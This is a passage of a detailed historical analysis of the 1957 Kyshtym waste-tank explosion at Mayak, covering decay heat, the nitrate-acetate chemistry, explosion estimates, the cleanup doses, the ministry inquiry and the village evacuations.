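A calculation of the heat in the tank can test these versions against each other.

### The heat in the tank

Each radioactive decay releases a small amount of energy, and in a large tank of liquid nearly all of it turns into heat. Physicists measure this energy in millions of electronvolts (1 MeV = 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules). In the table below, the shares of activity come from Batorshin and Mokrov, and the energies and half-lives are standard nuclear data. Each row lists a radionuclide and its decay product, with the half-life of the first.

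| Radionuclides | Share of activity | Half-life | Average energy per decay | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium-144, praseodymium-144 | 65.8% | 285 days | 0.68 MeV | 53 kW |
| Zirconium-95, niobium-95 | 24.8% | 64 days | 0.82 MeV | 24 kW |
| Strontium-90, yttrium-90 | 5.4% | 29 years | 0.57 MeV | 4 kW |
| Ruthenium-106, rhodium-106 | 3.7% | 372 days | 0.81 MeV | 4 kW |
| Cesium-137, barium-137m | 0.35% | 30 years | 0.4 MeV | under 1 kW |

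The average for the whole mixture is about 0.7 MeV per decay. The tank held 740 petabecquerels, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays per second, so:

7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays per second × 0.7 MeV × 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per MeV ≈ 83,000 watts

The waste in the tank gave off about 80 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of forty electric kettles. Boiling away a kilogram of water that is already at boiling point takes 2.26 million joules, so the tank would have lost about 3 tonnes of water a day if no heat had escaped.

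The tank originally held about 256 cubic meters of liquid, according to a slide presentation on Mayak (Korniushko, 2023) that cites Russian Wikipedia. That is plausible for a 300-cubic-meter tank and implies roughly 230 tonnes of water, which would take about eleven weeks to boil away at 3 tonnes a day. Heating the liquid to its boiling point and later heating the dry salts would add about two weeks. But the waste gave off more heat in the summer, when it was younger, which shortens the whole process to about ten weeks.

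If the tank was full, it must have lost its cooling by about 20 July. If cooling had failed on 1 September, less than half of the water would have boiled off by 29 September, even if no heat escaped. If something broke in September, the tank had already lost most of its water by then.

A full year without any cooling does not fit the September explosion either. Cerium-144 and zirconium-95 decay quickly, so the same waste would have produced nearly three times as much heat in April 1957 as in September. Without cooling, the tank would have dried out by mid-May. Most of the heat must have escaped until the summer, probably into water that still stood in the trench or occasionally flowed through it. The plant may therefore have shut down the heat exchanger in 1956, as Kabakchi and colleagues write, without the tank losing all its cooling until 1957. The specialists may have counted on this loss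 of heat when they judged the waste stable, and for months the tank would have behaved as they predicted.

The composition of the waste also fits Johnston's date for the last addition. Zirconium-95 and niobium-95 made up a quarter of the activity in September 1957. If the plant had added nothing since the middle of 1956, they would have made up only a few percent.

The heat given off by the waste can be found with a short calculation that needs only the number of curies in the tank and some figures from a physics handbook. The heat the trench could absorb is harder to calculate, but a reviewer could at least have asked what would happen if the water around the tank stopped flowing. No organization outside the ministry had the right to see the specialists' calculation.

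### Why nitrate and acetate explode

Mayak's chemists dissolved the reactor fuel in nitric acid, then added a base and acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Naseer explains that this turned the uranium and plutonium into solid acetate salts, and that no Western plant used the process. These steps left sodium nitrate and sodium acetate in the waste.

A dry mixture of nitrate and acetate salts can explode without oxygen from the air. Acetate contains carbon and hydrogen, which burn, and nitrate supplies the oxygen. Each nitrate ion has three oxygen atoms and releases one when it gets hot enough. Gunpowder works the same way, with potassium nitrate and charcoal. The explosion was chemical rather than nuclear, and radioactivity contributed only the heat that dried the salts and set them off.

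While water remained in the tank, the decay heat went into boiling it, and the waste stayed more than 200 °C below its ignition temperature. Once the water was gone, the heat warmed the salts instead. Sodium nitrate melts at about 308 °C and sodium acetate at about 324 °C, so at the 330 to 350 °C that most accounts give for the tank, the acetate fuel and the nitrate that supplied its oxygen were probably melting together. Batorshin and Mokrov report that laboratory tests on simulated waste later found an ignition temperature of 340 °C.

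Kabakchi and colleagues tested the reaction by heating samples of about 100 milligrams while recording their weight and the heat they gave off. One sample had 30 percent sodium acetate and 70 percent sodium nitrate by weight. It lost its water, began to react strongly at 385 °C and released 620 kilojoules per kilogram. A sample with 10 percent acetate began to react at 370 °C, but slowly, and released only 83 kilojoules. A calculated mixture with 4.4 percent acetate would not react by itself at all. In its balanced form, the reaction that they thought most likely is:

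2 CH₃COONa + 8 NaNO₃ → 4 CO₂ + 3 H₂O + Na₂O + 8 NaNO₂

The carbon dioxide and steam caused the damage. For a mixture close to this one, Kabakchi and colleagues calculated that each kilogram of salt would produce 92 liters of gas, measured at ordinary temperature and pressure. At that rate, thirty tonnes of salt would produce more than 2,700 cubic meters of gas inside a 300-cubic-meter tank, and the heat would expand it further. They estimated that the pressure reached up to 10 megapascals, about 100 times atmospheric pressure.

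Their samples started to react at a higher temperature than Mayak's simulated waste, perhaps partly because of their size. A 100-milligram sample loses heat to the apparatus almost as fast as it produces it. Tens of tonnes of salt keep their heat, so even a slow reaction warms the salt, which makes the reaction faster.

Kabakchi and colleagues also repeat a claim that a spark from a faulty gauge set off the salts, as does Johnston. Neither offers evidence for the spark, and the explosion destroyed the tank that would have held the gauge. At 340 °C the salts would not have needed a spark to explode.

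The composition of the waste also makes a nuclear explosion very unlikely. A chain reaction produces short-lived fission products such as iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, but the published lists of isotopes in the waste include none. The listed mixture matches that of reactor fuel stored for most of a year.

The tank contained plutonium, but it was too dilute for a chain reaction. Batorshin and Mokrov attribute 0.0043 percent of the activity to plutonium, which comes to about 14 kilograms if all of it was plutonium-239. Ondrejcsik and Vass give 0.002 percent, or between 6 and 7 kilograms. Even 14 kilograms in 256 cubic meters is only about 0.05 grams per liter, and a chain reaction in water needs about 7 grams per liter. According to Cochran and colleagues, Mayak stored the solution for a year to let it cool and then treated it again to extract more plutonium and uranium,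 so the tank was a stage in production as well as a place for waste.

### What the tank released

The explosion threw out 70 to 80 tonnes of waste. According to Batorshin and Mokrov, about 1.3 million curies of cerium-144 and its decay product left the site, along with about 500,000 curies of zirconium-95 and niobium-95. By their figures, only 54,000 curies of strontium-90 left the site, while another 490,000 stayed.

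Only about 7,000 curies of cesium-137 and its decay product left the site, far less than reactor waste would normally contain. Fission produces cesium-137 and strontium-90 in similar quantities, but in tank 14 the cesium had about a fifteenth of the strontium's activity. Kabakchi and colleagues report that American researchers noticed the shortfall in the 1970s and suggested that the plant had extracted cesium from the waste before storing it. Naseer, and later Ondrejcsik and Vass, describe the cloud as mainly cesium-137 and strontium-90, which does not fit these figures or Ondrejcsik and Vass's own list.

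Comparisons with other accidents depend on whether one counts all the radioactivity released or only what left the site. Ondrejcsik and Vass compare 740 petabecquerels from Mayak, nine tenths of which fell within a few kilometers of the tank, with 770 from Fukushima and 5,200 from Chernobyl. ATOMICA compares only the 2 million curies that spread beyond the site with 50 million from Chernobyl. The smaller figure better indicates the danger to the villages downwind, while the larger one matters for the soldiers, prisoners and plant workers near the tank.

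### The force of the explosion

The explosion threw the tank's concrete lid, which weighed about 160 tonnes, 25 meters and destroyed a brick wall 200 meters away. It also partly damaged the covers of tanks 7 and 13. The cloud rose to about a kilometer. Estimates of the explosion's energy, based on these effects and the chemistry of the waste, differ by a factor of about 70.

| Equivalent in TNT | Origin | Reported by |
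|---|---|---|
| 2.4–4.1 tonnes | Laboratory tests and modeling, 1995 | Kabakchi and colleagues |
| 5–10 tonnes | Bukharin's study, 1992 | Kabakchi and colleagues; Johnston gives the same range |
| 25–29 tonnes | Minsredmash's commission, 11 October 1957 | Korniushko |
| 70–100 tonnes | A commission on Chelyabinsk province that Mikhail Gorbachev ordered in 1991 | Cochran and colleagues; Naseer gives the same range |
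| 8–170 tonnes | Later estimates from the damage near the tank | Korniushko |

The ministry's estimate is the only one from the weeks after the explosion, when its investigators could still inspect the wreckage. However, it is poorly sourced, because Korniushko takes it from an encyclopedia article that anyone can edit. The figure of 70 to 100 tonnes has a clearer origin, but it comes from a commission that worked more than 33 years after the explosion.

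Kabakchi and colleagues' estimate of the explosion's force is lower than Bukharin's largely because they assumed 30 tonnes of dry salt. They calculated that each tonne had the force of 0.08 to 0.14 tonnes of TNT. With the 70 to 80 tonnes of salt that most accounts give, the same method yields roughly 6 to 11 tonnes of TNT, close to Bukharin's range. At the concentrations Cochran and colleagues report, a tank of this size would hold at most about 46 tonnes of the two salts, so the true amount may be somewhere between 30 and 70 tonnes.

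The modeled estimate could also be too low. It assumes that each nitrate loses only one of its three oxygen atoms, as in the small samples. In a sealed tank at much higher temperatures, the reaction could have gone further, using all the oxygen and releasing the nitrogen as gas. Based on standard chemical data, that complete reaction would release about 3,000 kilojoules per kilogram, nearly five times what Kabakchi and colleagues measured. The old waste was also richer in acetate than any of the Kabakchi samples, if the concentrations in Cochran and colleagues are right.

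Eighty tonnes of sodium nitrate and sodium acetate in the ideal proportions would release about as much energy as 53 tonnes of TNT if they reacted completely. The ministry's figure of 25 to 29 tonnes is therefore possible, but 70 to 100 tonnes would require the tank to have held much more salt or a stronger explosive. Naseer names ammonium nitrate, which is more energetic, but Kabakchi and colleagues treat the waste as sodium nitrate and mention ammonium nitrate only as part of the American researchers' earlier theory about the cesium.

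The physical damage does not settle how large the explosion was. The lid is the least useful evidence, because throwing its 160 tonnes a distance of 25 meters takes no more energy than about 5 kilograms of TNT contains. The height of the cloud suggests a small explosion. The formula that Kabakchi and colleagues use gives a height of about 1.1 kilometers for 4 tonnes of TNT, 1.6 kilometers for 25 tonnes and 2.1 kilometers for 100 tonnes.

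The collapse of the brick wall 200 meters away suggests a larger explosion. By standard blast tables, 4 tonnes of TNT on open ground would produce a pressure wave of about a tenth of an atmosphere at that distance, which breaks windows and cracks weak brickwork but would not usually bring down a sound wall. Twenty-five tonnes would produce about twice that pressure. Since nobody has published how well the wall was built, a range of about 5 to 30 tonnes seems the most defensible, and the lower half of that range fits the laboratory measurements better.

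### What the gauges could have shown

A working thermometer in tank 14 would have given the staff weeks of warning. After the cooling stopped, the liquid would have heated to its boiling point and stayed there for about two months. The reading on a level gauge would have fallen by more than 1 percent a day. Staff who saw either reading could have added water, which would have removed the danger for as long as they kept adding it. Once dry, the salts needed less than a week to heat from the boiling point of water to 340 °C.

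Neither gauge could have shown that the dry salts would explode, because that depended on the chemistry of the waste. Mayak measured the ignition temperature only after the accident. Specialists who believed the waste was stable without cooling might have seen a hot tank with a falling level as a minor problem. Kabakchi and colleagues call their own test "a relatively simple physicochemical experiment" and argue that designers should analyze such accidents before a plant opens. The chemistry was already familiar in 1957, since people had been making explosives from nitrates for centuries.

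Radioactive cooling water also gave the plant a warning that did not depend on the gauges. As their contents evaporated, tanks rose and broke their seals, contaminating the water. Staff could not have identified tank 14 from this, but it meant that the store as a whole was getting too little cooling, which they then reduced further.

The failed instruments could also have been replaced. After the explosion, crews drilled into the damaged store from above and lowered water pipes and temperature sensors through the holes. According to Batorshin and Mokrov, the crews first covered the drilling spots with up to 1.5 meters of clean soil, and the whole restoration took two to three months. By then the ground above the store was far more radioactive than in 1956, when the plant decided that tank 14 could operate without its heat exchanger.

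## The emergency on the site and the ministry's own inquiry

Much of the radioactivity that fell close to the tank landed on the plant, so Mayak's managers had to clean up the ground their own staff worked on. The archive study by Vasilenko and colleagues gives the fullest account of the cleanup. Three of its six authors worked for Mayak, one of them as chief engineer, so even the best figures come partly from the operator.

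### The first night

The explosion happened on a warm, dry Sunday. Mayak had no plan for a nuclear emergency. Brown writes that its leaders were out of town and were later found at the Moscow circus.

As the cloud passed over Plant 24, one of Mayak's reactor plants, the fixed radiation alarms went off in every room. Radiation monitoring staff at several plants found the ground outside contaminated and told the duty dispatcher. During the night, staff surveyed the site with portable meters, restricted traffic, stopped construction on contaminated ground and withdrew the sentries who had been in the cloud's path.

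Radiation readings around the waste store ranged from 360 to 1,000 roentgens an hour. The portable meters could read no higher than 360, so the lower figure may only be the top of their scale. The rate was 15 to 18 roentgens an hour in a military settlement and a prison camp about three kilometers from the tank. Anyone outdoors there would have received a plutonium worker's annual dose limit in about an hour.

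| People on the site on 29 September | Number | Dose per person, roentgens |
|---|---|---|
| Sentries at the radiochemical plant | 6 | 150 |
| Sentries at Plant 24 | 4 | 100 |
| Soldiers in two construction units | 3,115 | 107 |
| Prisoners | 1,002 | 79 |
| Soldiers in the guard unit | 730 | 52 |
| Firefighters | 22 | 27 |
| Plant workers on shift | 228 | 0.1–1.5 |

The plant workers were indoors, in protective clothing, and wore film badges that recorded their dose. The soldiers and prisoners, who were the most heavily exposed people on the site, were outdoors or in barracks that gave little shelter. They had no badges, and nobody had told them what the cloud was. They had no recorded doses until the early 1990s, when specialists conducting an archive search calculated the averages in the table from the radiation levels on the site and the time people had spent there.

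The plant finished moving them to clean ground on 30 September. Brown writes that prisoners living nearby "were left in place", which may describe the first night, since a dose of 79 roentgens at those radiation levels implies a wait of at least several hours. If the barracks stopped half the radiation, every three hours of delay added about 120,000 person-roentgens (the sum of everyone's doses), more than the 100,000 or so that Mayak's entire staff received in over two years of cleaning up.

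Fewer people were probably exposed because the explosion happened on a Sunday. Nobody was working at Plant 45, which made radioisotopes, or at Plant 35, a radiochemical plant under construction. Radiation reached 75 roentgens an hour at Plant 45 and 70 at Plant 35. On a weekday, some of the soldiers resting in the settlement might have been building Plant 35.

The explosion killed nobody outright, according to both Mayak and a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Brown writes that several dozen people with radiation poisoning went to the local hospital.

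### Plutonium production continued

Mayak's chief engineer, N. A. Semenov, ran an emergency headquarters that worked around the clock. A commission at the plant drew up the cleanup plan, which was approved by Slavsky, the minister, and A. D. Zverev, who headed one of the ministry's directorates. Batorshin and Mokrov describe the emergency center as made up of senior managers and experts from the plant and the ministry. The Ministry of Health took part through the directorate that ran the atomic industry's medical service.

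Vasilenko and colleagues write that the accident made production much harder but did not stop it. They cite no separate order to continue, and the decision appears to have been part of the plan. Batorshin and Mokrov list "routine production activity" among the plan's first priorities, along with cooling the damaged store, supplying power, water and heat, and radiation protection. If their list follows the plan that Slavsky and Zverev approved, the ministry decided that Mayak would go on making plutonium.

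Parts of the plant had to keep running. The explosion had broken the cooling system of the whole store, where the surviving tanks were still producing heat, and reactors need cooling even after they shut down. But supplying power and water for cooling did not require operating the reactors or dissolving more fuel. The radiochemical plant was adding to its waste while one of its waste stores was out of order for two to three months.

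The whole workforce of Plant 37, another reactor plant, also had to cross the center line of the fallout on the way to and from work. In the first days, each crossing exposed a worker to 0.32 roentgens, six times the normal limit for a full day. Over the last three months of 1957, the journeys added up to 3.3 roentgens per person, more than the average of 2.7 they received at work. Workers did not put on their badges until they reached the changing rooms, so the official records left these doses out.

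A halt of a few weeks while crews cleaned the roads would have avoided much of this. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone proposed one.

### How the cleaners worked

About 38,500 people took part in the cleanup or were on the site when the tank exploded. The largest group was some 20,000 soldiers and civilians from construction organizations, and the others included staff from every plant in the fallout.

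Their main method was to cover the ground with clean soil. They spread 93,500 cubic meters of it around the waste store, up to two meters deep in the worst places, and drove their machines only on ground they had already covered. Elsewhere they scraped off the top layer and dumped it in abandoned construction pits and ditches. They washed the roads, which made the verges much more radioactive, and then bulldozed the roadside soil back about 25 meters. Repair crews bricked up windows and laid wooden walkways. On 12 October a strong southeasterly wind moved the western edge of the contaminated strip a considerable distance, so some ground became contaminated two weeks after the explosion.

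By the end of March 1958 the method had cut the radiation level at the store by a factor of 500, and crews finished cleaning the site at the end of 1959.

### Dose limits

The rules in force since 1954 allowed a worker 15 roentgens a year, or 0.05 a day, and up to 25 a year in an accident. After the explosion, Minsredmash issued Order No. 560, which set a daily limit of 0.8 roentgens, 16 times the normal limit, for the radiochemical plant and the two other plants with the worst contamination. Anyone who reached 25 roentgens moved to clean work for three months and then had to return. The limits on the rest of the site were 0.2 roentgens a day and 15 a year.

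A worker receiving 0.8 roentgens a day would reach 25 roentgens after 31 working days and could start again after three months away. The order, as Vasilenko and colleagues summarize it, set no annual maximum for these three plants, so a worker could in principle have received 25 roentgens two or three times in a year. The highest recorded dose among the radiochemical plant's staff for 1958 was 53 roentgens, slightly more than twice that amount.

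The plant often failed to meet even the new limit of 0.8 roentgens per shift. In October 1957, 816 of the 1,704 badge wearers at the radiochemical plant exceeded it. By December the number had fallen to 126. In 1958, the plant's staff averaged 15.8 roentgens, still above the normal annual limit.

Soldiers and builders from outside did much of the dirtiest work. Civilian builders who reached the limit of 25 roentgens moved to clean jobs, and the army discharged soldiers who reached it. In 1958 between 200 and 500 people a month left the cleanup squads this way, from a workforce of 1,500 to 3,000. Vasilenko and colleagues write that practically everyone in the squads came close to 25 roentgens before leaving. The limit restrained doses, since most people stopped near it, but the managers also treated it as an amount each person could use up. About 10,500 of the participants received between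 25 and 30 roentgens. Among the builders at Plant 35, the average dose for 1958 was 24 roentgens and the highest was 78.

The dose records have large gaps. Only 13,704 of the 20,000 soldiers and builders have a recorded dose, and in 2019 their records were still on paper. Nobody has found dose records for the drivers who carried people and soil across the site. Staff in the "clean" zones wore no badges, because the plant did not have to report doses below 5 roentgens. Film badge readings could be wrong by 30 percent either way.

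Mayak claimed in a 2013 presentation that the accident caused no radiation sickness, acute or chronic. The 2019 study, co-written by Mayak's chief engineer, mentions several chronic cases among the cleanup workers whom doctors followed in the closed city. Discharged soldiers went home and were not in that group, so the number of cases among them is unknown.

### Keeping contamination out of the closed city

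Chelyabinsk-40 lay 10 to 12 kilometers from the tank, outside the path of the cloud. Three to five days after the explosion, radiation there was about a millionth of the level at the waste store. The danger to the city came from contamination brought in by its own workers. Ondrejcsik and Vass write that in the first hours cars, buses, clothes and shoes carried radioactive material into the streets, shops and schools.

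The plant set up checkpoints at the city gates, where guards measured vehicles for radiation and turned back the most contaminated. Workers went through radiation checks when they left the plants and when they entered the canteens. The authorities also checked food, schools, kindergartens and homes, and confiscated contaminated food, clothes, shoes, banknotes and coins. They had the city's lawns dug over and the fallen leaves removed, and gave residents written instructions for cleaning their homes.

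The soldiers and temporary workers who were cleaning the plant could not enter the city. Brown describes this as part of a successful effort to keep the permanent staff. In the months after the explosion, 3,000 employees quit their well-paid jobs and left, and the managers spent 11 million rubles persuading the rest that the city was safe. People stopped leaving, and some who had left asked to come back when they saw how empty the shops were elsewhere.

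Within days, Chelyabinsk-40 had food checks and written advice. These precautions were sensible, although the wind had already kept the worst of the fallout away from the city. They also show how quickly Mayak and the ministry could act for residents when they would otherwise have lost their skilled workers. The cleanup soldiers got a dose limit and a ban on entering the city.

### The commission

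The sources give three dates for the ministry's inquiry. On 3 October, four days after the explosion, a commission chaired by Slavsky signed a report on its causes. Korniushko cites a conclusion dated 11 October that contained the ministry's estimate of the explosion's force. Mayak's archive also holds a report dated 25 November by a Minsredmash commission. One commission may have produced all three documents over eight weeks, or there may have been more than one. Vasilenko and colleagues list the first and last by title but do not quote them or name any member except Slavsky.

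They also do not record who appointed the commission. Slavsky was the minister, so either he appointed it himself or the order came from the Council of Ministers or the Party leadership. In both cases he led an investigation into his own ministry.

Slavsky was in a less awkward position than his predecessor, Pervukhin, would have been. He had been minister for only nine weeks, and the plant had reportedly shut down the tank's heat exchanger in 1956, before he took office. But the tank seems to have lost the last of its cooling in July 1957, around the time he became minister. He had also helped choose where Mayak sent its liquid waste in 1951. He was now approving the plan under which production continued, so an inquiry that criticized the plant for putting output first would also have criticized his own decision that month.

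The commission can hardly have examined the store closely before its first report on 3 October, because at 360 roentgens an hour an investigator would have reached the accident limit of 25 roentgens in about four minutes. The report must have rested mostly on logbooks, interviews and what investigators could see from a distance. The commission had reason to work quickly, because 19 other tanks stood in the same store and the ministry needed to know whether another might explode.

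Nothing in the published record shows that anyone outside Minsredmash received the reports or could challenge them. Mayak's chart of the chain of command during the cleanup puts the Council of Ministers at the top and includes the Ministry of Health and the executive committee of Chelyabinsk province, but it does not show that any of these bodies reviewed the inquiry. The Council of Ministers must have known that there had been a serious accident, since the state budget paid for the property that evacuated villagers lost. It is unclear whether the Council also learned why the tank had exploded. The chart shows no Party body. Slavsky almost certainly reported to the Party leadership, but these accounts do not include what he told it.

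### What the inquiry found and changed

Mayak's own specialists blame the cooling system, and Batorshin and Mokrov also blame a breach of the cooling rules, without naming who broke them or who had approved the change. If this explanation comes from the 1957 reports, the commission identified the immediate cause correctly. Later experiments by Kabakchi and colleagues support this explanation, and in 1980 American researchers without access to Mayak's records had already proposed that overheated waste exploded.

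Avramenko, Averin and colleagues (2000), in *Radiation accident of 1957 and Eastern-Urals radioactive trace*, also used laboratory experiments to determine the energy of the explosion and what it produced. Their work was not independent of the plant, since one of them, Mokrov, later presented Mayak's account in Vienna. The commission's estimate of 25 to 29 tonnes of TNT is toward the lower end of the 8 to 170 tonnes later estimated from the damage. This is a reasonable result, given that the investigators had less than two weeks and could not search the site because it was too radioactive.

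Neither Vasilenko and colleagues nor Batorshin and Mokrov name anyone the ministry punished. As chief engineer, Semenov had been one of the managers responsible for the plant's technical condition, and he ran the cleanup.

The ministry acted on the other tanks. On 23 October, 24 days after the explosion, Zverev approved a list of urgent safety measures for three numbered complexes, apparently waste stores. Crews restored cooling to the damaged store through boreholes, and Mayak's instrument bureau built and installed new gauges there. At least 28 of its staff worked on the gauges in the last months of 1957, receiving doses of up to 15 roentgens, a full year's normal allowance. Installing the gauges before the tank was filled would have been much safer. Mayak later closed the store. It filled the remains of tank 14 with grout and the two damaged tanks beside it with clay, then cleaned the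 others and filled them with water.

The ministry did not quickly remove the explosive ingredients from its waste. According to Kabakchi and colleagues, Soviet plants still used the acetate process in the 1960s, so their waste could still explode if it dried out. Cooling and working gauges therefore remained essential. Changing the process would have meant redesigning the chemistry the ministry used to obtain its plutonium, a much larger step than repairing a cooling system.

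The most important matter for an inquiry was probably the specialists' reportedly mistaken calculation that the waste would stay stable without cooling. No account explains who checked the calculation in 1956, whether anyone objected, or why the plant did not revisit it when gauges failed. No account mentions the commission asking why the designers had built a store that nobody could repair, why thousands of soldiers and prisoners lived three kilometers from it, or whether production targets had made it harder to take a faulty tank out of use. The question about production targets would have led to the ministry's own instructions to Mayak. The full reports may address some of these points.

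An outside chemist could have helped with the calculation. Kabakchi and colleagues take the temperature at which nitrate and organic material begin to react, 360 to 400 °C, from a Soviet explosives textbook published in 1960. Explosives specialists were therefore working on this kind of reaction at about the time Mayak's staff judged the waste safe, and the ministry could have shown them the composition of the waste without saying where it came from.

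## Evacuation, food controls and the closed land

The ministry commission that investigated the explosion also chose the first villages to evacuate. On 2 October 1957, three days after the tank exploded, it adopted an emergency program for the countryside northeast of Mayak. Officials were to move people out of the nearest villages, inspect food and fodder, measure the strontium-90 on the ground and close the most contaminated land. *Determination of the Actual Term of Relocation* (Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova, 2025) lists the decrees behind each removal. The Council of Ministers did not issue its resolution on the first villages until 12 November, about a month after the villagers had left. Minsredmash issued a top-secret order a week later.

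### Mapping the fallout

Within 10 or 11 hours of the explosion, the cloud had left a strip of contamination about 300 kilometers long, which scientists call the East Urals Radioactive Trace. That night Mayak's staff measured gamma radiation along the strip's center line, as far as 105 kilometers from the tank, so they knew almost at once which villages lay in the cloud's path.

Between 10 and 20 October, survey teams took readings and soil samples up to 350 kilometers away, in Chelyabinsk, Sverdlovsk and Tyumen provinces. Surveys by car followed in November and December, and by aircraft in February 1958. The first map of the contamination dates from 25 January 1958, nearly four months after the explosion. The contours show strontium-90. *Радиационные аварии на Южном Урале* ("Radiation Accidents in the Southern Urals"), by Soyfer, Degteva and colleagues, gives the areas inside the two highest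 contours.

| Strontium-90 above | Area | What lay inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Ci/km² | 23,000 km² | 217 settlements with about 270,000 people |
| 2 Ci/km² | 1,000 km² | 22 settlements, all later emptied |
| 10 Ci/km² | 400 km² | The more heavily contaminated half of the strip near the plant |
| 100 Ci/km² | 117 km² | The land closest to the plant, with up to about 600 Ci/km² |

The lowest contour marked the smallest amount surveyors could reliably detect, about twice what the world's bomb tests had already left on the ground. Published sizes for the trace differ mostly because they use different contours. The Soviet report of 1989, as ATOMICA summarizes it, describes a strip 105 kilometers long and 8 to 9 kilometers wide, which is close to the area inside the 2 Ci/km² contour. Brown gives 30 miles by four, or about 310 square kilometers, which is nearer to the area above 10 Ci/km².

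### The first three villages

About 1,100 people lived in Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva, the villages closest to the tank. They left between 7 and 14 days after the explosion. Officials had them wash and change all their clothes, and gave them new housing. The authorities then destroyed their houses and outbuildings, slaughtered the livestock and buried it on the spot.

Some sources add a fourth village, Kirpichiki, to this group. Akleyev and colleagues write that its people left within ten days along with the others. But Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova used the database of exposed residents to calculate how many people left each village every year, and found that Kirpichiki lost only about 9 percent of its population in 1957. They normally required a loss of at least 15 percent before counting a small village's losses as forced removal. Other documents persuaded them that part of the village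 had moved that year, but the rest did not leave until 1958. The commission had ordered the removal in October, before surveyors discovered that Kirpichiki was less contaminated than they had thought.

The people of the first three villages had received an average of 0.57 sieverts by the time they left, according to Soyfer and colleagues. *Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Measurements of Absorbed Dose in Teeth* (Wieser, Vasilenko and colleagues, 2014) gives 650 to 1,300 milligray from external radiation alone. The figures would roughly agree if the second is the dose in the air, because internal organs receive about 70 percent of that.

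Brown reports readings of 400 microroentgens a second in several villages, enough to give a life-threatening dose within a month. That is 1.4 roentgens an hour, or nearly 350 roentgens over ten days spent entirely outdoors. People spent much of the day inside houses that blocked part of the radiation, so an actual dose of around 1 gray is plausible.

The evacuees had also been eating contaminated food. Before leaving, each took in an estimated 50,000 becquerels of strontium-90, nearly the annual limit of 52,000 that officials later set, and about 6 million becquerels of cerium-144.

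The plant had moved the soldiers and prisoners near the tank to uncontaminated ground by 30 September. The villagers waited at least another six days for evacuation, although Mayak had gamma readings from the first night. Each day they stayed, they received an average of roughly 0.07 sieverts, more than a plutonium worker's annual limit would allow in five months. Evacuating 1,100 people within three days would have been difficult, but soldiers and trucks were available, and it was clear even without a finished map that these villages had to be evacuated first.

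### The line at 2 curies

The authorities set the official boundary of the contaminated zone at 2 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometer, which they considered the most that people could safely live with. Akleyev and colleagues do not say who proposed this figure. Minsredmash held the measurements, and the governments of the Soviet Union and the Russian republic issued the resolutions that put the evacuations into effect.

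Officials seem to have reached the threshold of 2 Ci/km² in stages. In early 1958 they set up a 700-square-kilometer "sanitary protection zone", where nobody could live or farm, and drew its edge somewhere between 2 and 4 Ci/km². The first large group of villages moved after that had more than 4 Ci/km², and later removals included those with more than 2. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova give these two thresholds in the opposite order, but moving the less contaminated villages first would have made little sense.

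Akleyev and colleagues write that decisions about protecting the population were based on contamination levels and doses, and that nobody assessed whether the measures were economically worthwhile. Brown says that the high cost of rebuilding villages led the authorities to buy up contaminated produce instead of moving more people. Both could be right if cost played no part in setting contamination and dose limits but restricted what officials did when those limits were exceeded. Difficulty finding housing for residents delayed the evacuation of Kazhakul and Skorinovo, which officials had planned for 1958.

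According to later reconstructions of villagers' diets, a resident took in about 7,500 becquerels of strontium-90 between the explosion and the end of October 1958 for each curie per square kilometer of contamination. At the line, 2 Ci/km², that comes to 15,000 becquerels in 13 months, less than a third of the annual limit. Residents would have reached the limit from strontium alone at about 7 Ci/km². By this measure the line left a reasonable margin for people living just outside it, though intake varied between families and the calculation leaves out the other radioactive substances in the food.

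Many of the people inside the line stayed there for a year or more.

### The later removals

On 27 February 1958, a month after the first map, the Council of Ministers ordered the evacuation of seven villages with 2,280 people. They moved in June, about 250 days after the explosion. Another twelve villages, with 8,300 people, followed between 330 and 670 days after the explosion, under resolutions that the government of the Russian republic passed in July 1958 and February 1959. Minsredmash issued its own order after each resolution.

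Akleyev and colleagues report the percentage by which each evacuation reduced the dose people would have received had they stayed. Combining these percentages with the average doses from Soyfer and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the dose avoided per person.

| Removal after the explosion | Villages | People | Average dose before leaving | Share of dose avoided | Dose avoided per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
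| 7–14 days | 3 | 1,100 | 0.57 Sv | 94% | about 9 Sv |
| About 250 days | 7 | 2,280 | 0.17 Sv | 41% | about 0.12 Sv |
| 330–670 days | 12 | 8,300 | about 0.06 Sv | 34% to 10% | 0.01–0.03 Sv |

The first group received 0.57 sieverts, and evacuation prevented the other 94 percent of the dose they would have received, or about 9 sieverts (0.57 ÷ 0.06 × 0.94). The first evacuation accounted for about 95 percent of the combined dose that all the evacuations prevented, although it covered fewer than one in ten of the people who moved. Most of the fallout decayed within months, so delaying evacuation lost most of the benefit.

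The last 8,300 people evacuated left their homes to avoid about as much radiation as one to three CT scans deliver. Akleyev and colleagues conclude that the late evacuations were not sufficiently justified and may have left people worse off. The case for moving them was somewhat stronger when judged by the dose to bone marrow, because strontium-90 remains in the soil for decades. But moving people after 670 days prevented only 20 percent of that dose.

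The percentages come from a 1997 paper by G. N. Romanov, a co-author of Soyfer's who worked at Mayak's experimental research station. He was therefore calculating how well his own employer's evacuation had worked, though his results are easier to trust because they are not favorable to the plant's later removals.

### How many people moved

The three groups add up to 11,680 people from 22 villages. *Кыштымская авария 1957 года* ("The Kyshtym Accident of 1957"), a Russian news article (Life.ru, 2026), gives a higher count, attributed to Mayak specialists, of 12,763 people from 24 settlements "in different periods".

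Sources differ on the number of villages mostly because they count them differently. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova list 20 in Chelyabinsk province, and three more were in Sverdlovsk province, for a total of 23. The usual total of 22 appears to leave out Kirpichiki. The researchers' database also has 22, but it includes Kirpichiki and treats Troshkovo and Maloye Troshkovo ("Little Troshkovo") as one village. The 24th settlement and the additional 1,083 people remain unidentified. They may have moved later, which would fit the article's wording.

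Lower evacuation totals often cover a smaller area. Soyfer and colleagues give 10,200 people from three districts of Chelyabinsk province, and the Soviet announcement that the Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 gave 10,000. About 1,000 people moved from Sverdlovsk province, which would explain much of the gap between these figures and 11,680.

Akleyev and colleagues also say that about 18,000 people lived in the zone's 22 villages and that the authorities moved them all within two years. They do not explain why this is over 6,000 more than the number they list as resettled. Some people may have left before officials came for them, or the larger figure may include temporary residents.

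### Food without limits

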